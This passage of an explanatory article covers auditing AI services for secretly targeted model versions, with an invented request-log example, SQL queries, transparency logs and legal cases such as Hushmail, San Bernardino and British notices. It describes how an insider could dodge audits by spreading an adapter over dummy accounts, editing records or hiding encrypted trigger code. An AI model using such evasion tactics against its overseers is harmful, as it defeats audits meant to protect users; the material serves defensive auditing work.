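If the system prompt includes the date or the user's location, many users will have different hashes for innocent reasons. The provider can hash the fixed text and record the inserted details separately. The auditor still has to read those details, because somebody could hide an instruction for one user among them.

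### Two requests that differ only in the adapter

In this invented example, two people sent requests to the same service a few seconds apart:

| Field | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 3 November 2026 | 14:02:11 | 14:02:15 |
| Account | u-4417 | u-9052 |
| Model requested | large-2 | large-2 |
| Model that answered | large-2 | large-2 |
| Routing rule | default | default |
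| Rollout group | general | general |
| Server release hash | a114… | a114… |
| Release signer | key 3 | key 3 |
| Weights hash | 51ae… | 51ae… |
| Adapter name | style | style |
| Adapter hash | 8b20… | c07d… |
| System prompt hash | e93f… | e93f… |
| Settings hash | 2d66… | 2d66… |

Apart from the account and the time, only the adapter hash differs. If the provider had recorded just the adapter's name, the two requests would have looked the same.

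The auditor now wants to know how many other accounts got c07d…. In SQL, a common language for searching databases, this query finds every adapter that served fewer than five accounts in November:

```
SELECT adapter_hash,
       COUNT(DISTINCT account) AS accounts
FROM answers
WHERE answered_at >= '2026-11-01'
  AND answered_at <  '2026-12-01'
GROUP BY adapter_hash
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT account) < 5
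ORDER BY accounts;
```

Suppose the provider's records list adapter c07d… with one account and another adapter with two. The auditor looks up the approvals for both. The second adapter is a customer's own fine-tuned model, which the customer is testing on two accounts. For c07d…, the same engineer uploaded and approved the file, and nobody can give a reason for it. This doesn't prove targeting, but the engineer needs to explain it.

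The auditor should repeat the query separately for the weights, system prompts, routing rules and settings, because grouping by all of them at once produces far too many alarms. If a service runs 20 experiments with two groups each, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. With a million accounts spread evenly among them, about 39% of accounts would have a combination that no other account had.

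An attacker who knows the threshold can also exceed it by giving the adapter to a few dummy accounts. The auditor should therefore look at some variants above the threshold too, especially those whose accounts are mostly new.

### How records fail

The engineer who added c07d… may also be able to edit the records. Changing one entry to 8b20… would make the second request look normal. The auditor might still detect the edit by checking a system that the engineer doesn't control, such as the storage server's record of which machine downloaded c07d….

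Records may also be gone by the time anybody asks for them. Notepad++ users learned the cause of their false updates more than six months after the first known one, so a provider that kept records for 30 days would have had none from the start of the attack. Halpin's example of what happens without a lasting record is Juniper, a maker of network equipment. Somebody had altered its firmware so that outsiders could decrypt customers' traffic. The flaw had reportedly been there for over three years, but it was unclear which version had introduced it.

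Privacy rules can also make the query miss an adapter sent to only one user. A provider may replace account names with pseudonyms that change every day, so that its staff can't follow one person's activity. If one targeted user received adapter c07d… every day in November, the query would count that user as 30 accounts and leave the adapter off the list. A pseudonym that lasts for the whole audit period avoids this, but it lets anyone with the records link a month of one person's requests.

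### Making records harder to falsify

As soon as the provider creates a record, it can send a copy to an outside organisation that won't let anybody change it. This reduces privacy, because a second organisation now knows who used the service and when, and intruders or authorities can target its copy too. The provider can limit the loss of privacy by identifying users only by pseudonyms in the copies and keeping the list that links pseudonyms to accounts. The auditor then needs information from both organisations to identify anyone.

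Two-person approval reveals very little about users when a change applies to everybody. But if the change is for one customer, such as a build that fixes a crash for a lawyer, the second approver needs to know who the customer is and what went wrong. The Update Framework, a system for securing software updates, applies a similar idea by using separate keys to sign the program files, the list of current files and the list's timestamp, so one stolen key is less useful. Halpin objects that the framework keeps only the latest list and gives users no explicit way to find out whether somebody has targeted them.

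A provider can also put each day's records into a hash tree, as public software logs do, and publish the top hash. Any later change to a record would then be detectable. In Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE system, the provider can sign the hashes it sends to a customer so that it can't later deny sending them.

Published hashes reveal very little, but anyone can guess the contents of a short record and check each guess by hashing it, as Kaspersky did with the ASUS targets' network addresses. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. If the server recorded the wrong adapter, the hash will still match the false entry, so publishing a hash doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

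### How Google limits insider releases

Google describes an entry in its Android log as a "certificate of intent", meaning the company intended to release the file. Whether an entry shows that intent depends on who can add one. Google engineer Billy Lau told Help Net Security that no single person can publish a file "without triggering comprehensive cryptographic verification", because the company separates writing code from building and signing it. He also thinks the log deters insiders, who would know that everyone could see an unauthorised change.

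This is the company's own description, and at least one unintended file has reached the log. On 4 December 2025, Google accidentally added an internal test package to the production log as entry 39 while expanding its release system. Google called this a process error and said that it had fixed the process and that the entry would stay in the log permanently.

The mistake shows that Google leaves embarrassing entries in place, and that entries don't always reflect what the company intended. The test package was easy to recognise because its name included "internal" and the log was still short. An insider would choose an ordinary name, and the entry would be one of more than a million.

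### What authorities have demanded, ordered and received

Controls on individual employees don't help when an authority gives an order to the whole company, because the company can tell every approver to agree. Accounts of these cases often don't distinguish between what an authority asked for, what a court ordered and what the company did. Some demands never reach a court. Halpin writes that LEAP, an encrypted email project for activists, refused a request for a "back door key" that it received when it tried to incorporate.

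#### Hushmail, 2007

Hushmail was a Canadian email service that claimed even its own employees couldn't read customers' encrypted messages. *Encrypted E-Mail Company Hushmail Spills to Feds* (Singel, 2007) reported that the claim didn't seem to apply to people named in a Canadian court order. In June 2007 the company gave US officials 12 CDs of emails for a case against alleged steroid dealers.

Hushmail's original service encrypted messages on the user's computer with a Java applet, a small program that the browser downloaded. In 2006 Hushmail added a more convenient option that encrypted them on its server, where somebody could copy the user's passphrase. breakallchains' *Hushmail open to Feds with court orders* (2007) quotes Wired magazine's conclusion that the authorities "seemed" to have made Hushmail use this weakness.

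The applet had a weakness too. Wired's Kevin Poulsen (2007), in *Journalist's query*, asked Hushmail whether a court could make it send one user a modified applet that would reveal the user's private key. He noted that viewing the web page's source wouldn't expose the change, because it would be in the compiled code. Later that month, Hushmail revised its description of its security. According to Singel (2007), in *Hushmail To Warn Users of Law Enforcement Backdoor*, it confirmed that it would eavesdrop under a court order even on applet users.

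But Hushmail's technology chief, Brian Smith, wouldn't say exactly what the company had done in the steroid case, according to *Hushmail CTO interviewed*, a mailing-list post from the time. He did say that it complied only with orders against specific accounts. Hushmail certainly handed over emails and acknowledged that it could target individual applet users, but these sources contain no evidence that it sent anyone a modified applet.

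#### The San Bernardino iPhone, 2016

After the mass shooting in San Bernardino in December 2015, the FBI wanted to search an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 the government asked a court to order Apple to help, and Judge Sheri Pym did so the same day.

Under the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, Apple had to do three things: disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay between attempts that software had added. The order suggested a signed software file that would work like this:

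1. Apple would put the phone's unique identifier in the file, so that it would run only on that phone.
2. The government or Apple would load the file into the phone's temporary memory, without changing the installed operating system.
3. The FBI would try passcodes. If the phone was at Apple's premises, it would do this through a remote connection.

Under the order, Apple could propose another method, and it had five business days to ask for relief if it found the order unreasonably burdensome. The order didn't require Apple to hand over its master signing key, which Halpin's paper says the FBI wanted. Apple would have signed the file itself.

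Prosecutors demanded a version of Apple's software for one phone, and a judge ordered Apple to provide it. Apple (2016) asked the court to cancel the order, and the court set a hearing for 22 March. The hearing never took place, because the government got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case. Apple never delivered the software.

#### British notices

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which can require the company to change its service so that the authorities can get access to data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the government doesn't publish these notices and recipients aren't allowed to disclose them. A company that refuses to answer an investigator may therefore be legally barred from answering.

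Apple received a notice in January 2025 and challenged it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, used "assumed facts" so that it could hold public hearings without confirming the notice's real terms. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on those facts, Apple had to maintain a way to disclose data from iCloud backups anywhere in the world and remove encryption "where practicable". The authorities would still have needed warrants naming particular people, organisations or premises, or covering several of them in one investigation.

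In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain. This optional feature encrypts iCloud data so that even Apple can't read it. In August 2026, Singh reported in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that Britain had withdrawn its first demand for access and issued a new notice limited to British users, and that Apple was also challenging the new notice.

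None of this was officially public. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about the notice. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), did not confirm until 19 November that the government had given Apple a notice. They issued two other judgments that they couldn't publish.

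Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the notice's contents remain secret and that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One question for the tribunal is whether the government can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

The public terms concern stored data, not updates, and don't show that Britain has ordered a targeted update or that Apple has delivered one. Apple has said it never built a backdoor into any of its products, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The one visible result is that British users can't turn on a feature that other users can. Someone comparing accounts would detect this but would probably class it as an ordinary regional difference.

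#### Australian notices

Australia's Telecommunications Act also provides for technical capability notices. It includes penalties, a section on unauthorised disclosure, and section 317ZG, which bars the government from making a company build a "systemic weakness" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

This ban may still allow some backdoored updates. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes a weakness selectively introduced into technology connected with a particular person. A notice still can't require a selective weakness if it is likely to endanger other people's information. The ban therefore protects the person under investigation less than it protects other people, and a file like the one in the San Bernardino order might be lawful if the company could keep it from harming anyone else.

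### The case for targeted access

In 2016, the US Department of Justice argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that it had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, who was not the attacker. It said that the phone might contain crucial evidence about a massacre, and that only Apple had the technical means to help but had refused to do so voluntarily. On this view, the identifier in the file was a safeguard because it kept other people's phones out of the search.

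The Home Office similarly argues that investigators need its powers against terrorism and child sexual abuse, that the law has strict safeguards, and that privacy and public safety are compatible. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* said that Apple had for several years lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals.

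Apple replies that any such access weakens security for all its users, because others could misuse it. The disagreement is largely about whether a company can confine the method to one case. The San Bernardino file wouldn't have run on a second phone, but Apple would have had the code to make another one quickly, and the next court might have found the work less burdensome. A log can't resolve this disagreement, and an investigator who finds a targeted file can't conclude that it is illegal, because it may be part of a lawful search.

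### Do public logs make covert delivery infeasible?

davek claims that full binary transparency, in which every release has to appear in a public log, "makes covert distribution infeasible". An authority could still order a company to release a targeted version openly, so a log would threaten the secrecy of an order rather than its legal force.

Under the San Bernardino order, the government planned to load Apple's file onto a phone it had already seized, so no user would have been there to compare hashes. A log would have helped only if the phone itself rejected unlogged software. Apple would then have had to log the file, and anyone could have seen that an extra release existed.

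An authority could avoid an extra release by ordering the company to hide a condition in an ordinary one, like the list of targets in the altered ASUS program. Supporters of logs can reply that millions of people would then have the evidence, and that Kaspersky identified the ASUS targets. But Kaspersky could do so only because a computer can guess network addresses. If the condition depended on a long random account number, and the extra code were encrypted with that number, researchers might find that something was hidden without learning whom it was for or what it did.

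A log of installed programs can't record a change made only on the company's servers. davek argues that servers need transparency too, and that hardware proof for servers is "security theater" if nobody can verify the user's device. Making both verifiable is a reasonable design, but most services don't offer it. This gap is serious because Hushmail's server-side encryption and the assumed terms of Britain's first notice both gave access to data through the provider's servers. Even a complete log of Apple's or Hushmail's programs could have shown nothing unusual.

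An order could also cover the log. The authority could make the company add the altered file to it, or show the target a separate copy. Halpin proposes two defences against the separate copy. Users would check the log through Tor, a network that hides their internet address, so the operator wouldn't know whom to deceive. Their devices would also refuse an update unless every witness had signed it, so an order would have to reach all the witnesses, perhaps in several countries. Halpin's witnesses would also rebuild and inspect the source code, so they might catch an altered file that the company logs openly.

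Google's logs don't yet work like this. davek describes them as "independently witnessed", but the public witness network for the app log was still a plan in November 2026. Outsiders also can't tell whether an unfamiliar hash comes from a rare phone or a secret order.

"Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word for any log now protecting Google's apps. It would be more accurate for open-source software with reproducible builds, if devices refused unlogged files and the log had witnesses in several countries. Even then, someone would have to find the backdoor in the source code, and the provider's servers would need separate protection.

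### What the law makes providers disclose

No AI law adopted by late 2026 appears to require a provider to tell users that their version of a model differs from other people's. The closest rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but not which adapter or system prompt it is using. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act also requires automatic logs, which providers must keep for at least six months. The logging duties did not yet apply in late 2026. They also don't specify the fields in the sample record above, and they usually don't cover ordinary chatbots.

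The EU's AI Office can request documents about general-purpose models and test the models, but the AI Act doesn't require providers to check whether different accounts get the same model. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the report doesn't cover who received which version.

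European data protection law may be more useful to a single user, because it lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. An account's experiment group, adapter name and routing decisions would probably count as personal data, so it's worth asking for each by name, and soon, before the company deletes them. But governments can restrict this right for criminal investigations and national security, so a reply that lists nothing unusual doesn't rule out a secret order.
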